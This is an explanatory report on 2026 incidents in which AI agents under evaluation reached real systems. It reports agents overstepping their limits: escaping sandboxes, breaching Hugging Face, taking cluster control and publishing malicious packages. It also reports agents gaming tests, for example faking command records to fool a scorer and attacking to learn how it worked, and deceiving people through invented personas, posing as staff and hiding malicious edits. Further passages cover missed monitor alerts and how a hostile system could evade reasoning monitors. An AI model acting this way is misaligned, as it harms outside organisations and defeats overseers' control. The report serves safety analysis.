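In the best-documented incidents of 2026, no AI system had to persuade a gatekeeper. In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. OpenAI had left off safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two barriers the company relied on: the sandboxes had no internet access, and the agents in them could not communicate with each other.

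Both barriers failed at the software store. Agents had been leaving each other messages there since May, and on 8 July they used previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of its production machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained login details and some internal data. By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

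Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connected to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI could have found out much sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

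OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining the agents' behaviour. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs have this problem.

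The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

OpenAI chose which dates METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed scope did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

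OpenAI has since locked away the research model, isolated its sandboxes more strictly and restricted their internet access. It is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible. It now requires automatic monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by reward). After a severe alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent sending a command every 1.4 seconds, as the agents in Unit 42's cases did, could send nearly 1,300 in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants to fully automate shutdowns in severe cases.

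### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to retrieve a hidden piece of data from an invented target. They were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and Anthropic's staff believed this too. But the models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environment.

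In the most serious case, Claude took login details from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude then used to gain further access. In the third, it broke into a company's web application. Claude needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

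Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before the review. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first signs. It has promised continuous monitoring and closer checks on its partners.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The company has an interest in that view, but the open connection supports it, since the misconfiguration explains how Claude reached these organisations. The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain why two of the three models continued, and their behaviour is harder to excuse. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real but continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation.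 The newest model stopped once it had evidence that the target was real.

### False identities in a British test

AISI's agents didn't have to escape either, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* described 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had sealed the agents off from its other systems, and none tried to break through that barrier. But AISI had put no technical barrier between the agents and the public, and relied on the models' training to keep them on task.

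In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. The most serious actions targeted an open-source project. An agent proposed a change containing malicious code, then invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The operation resembled the one against XZ Utils, but it lasted days instead of years. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

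AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Its security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI is now introducing monitors that watch tests as they run, and testers have to justify giving a model internet access.

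Mistakes in some of the tasks made them look unsolvable within the rules, which may have encouraged the agents. But an agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed. Anthropic later reviewed the case and found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Telling the model it was dealing with real developers didn't reliably stop it. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to act this way.

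### Cases from the autumn

Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that an agent took customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a software company, in October. A researcher came forward to say that the agent, which ran on ARTEX, had escaped from a sandbox during a test. The claim that the agent escaped rests on this researcher's account. WorkOS listed four gaps in its own security that had let the agent in.

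Trajectory Labs, a research company, deliberately gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Epoch AI runs a mathematics test, and the agents had to obtain its official answers to problems that didn't exist. On 20 October about 40 agents started probing Epoch's real website, and some posed as Epoch staff. The researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and found the real server again. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* adds that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though Epoch could not confirm this.

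On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. This doesn't look like an attempt to pass a test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training its models to resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure.

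### Was there a sound barrier to defeat?

| Incident | What stood between the agents and outsiders | Time until the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A tested sandbox with unknown flaws | 11 days from 8 July, after missed signs in May and June |
| Anthropic | Nothing, by mistake | About three months for the earliest case |
| AISI | Nothing technical, by choice | Three days |

Of the three summer incidents, only OpenAI's involved agents defeating a barrier, so it most strongly supports the worry that capable systems will break out. But the barrier depended on a complicated program that nobody had proved correct, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for.

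Anthropic's case is almost no evidence about whether a properly built barrier would have held, because there wasn't one. It does show that a developer can be wrong for months about whether a barrier exists. AISI's case is evidence about a different safeguard, the training meant to keep a model within its task, which failed in about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs.

### A test goal is not hostility

The agents in the summer incidents seem to have been trying to complete a test, not to harm anyone or gain their freedom, though this doesn't make the damage any smaller. A Hugging Face employee who studied the intrusion told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But METR counted 533 agents on the message board before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in.

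The motive matters more for predicting whether anyone would catch a hostile system. OpenAI's agents were easy to notice because they overloaded the software store until it stopped working and wrote their plans in plain language. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of commands, but the fakes it found were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. They made little effort to disguise their reasoning. A hostile system would have good reason to do so, and monitors that read reasoning might then miss the attack. A hostile system would therefore probably be harder to catch than these incidents suggest, but the incidents aren't evidence that one exists.

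### Two readings

The pessimistic view is that human containment fails against any sufficiently capable system. A useful system needs openings in its containment, and the safety of each opening depends on assumptions about software and people. A more capable system can test more of those assumptions than its guards can, so it eventually finds a false one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took the Hugging Face incident as a sign of what is coming. Hindustan Times quotes him asking how people can "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves".

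The argument's weakest step is the assumption that there is always something false to find. A developer who keeps the openings small enough to verify might leave nothing false to find, and the proofs that no procedure can judge every program don't rule this out. None of these incidents involved such a design.

The other reading is that these were ordinary engineering errors. A threat-hunting manager at Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that security teams have dealt with overlooked connections and excessive permissions for decades. Forescout sells security products, but the details largely support him. The testers could have closed the internet connections, kept the agents apart, run the monitors and acted on the alerts. OpenAI also found that using ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software can reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure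 during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

The engineering reading seems to better explain what went wrong in July. It is less reassuring about the future, because most of these remedies were already well known, yet three organisations that specialise in dangerous AI abilities had left some out. Such mistakes are also common. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

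Fixing the mistakes one at a time may not be enough either. When OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had compromised the software store, it took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw. In September the company delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had behaved in unauthorised ways, so it evidently didn't think better sandboxes would solve the whole problem.
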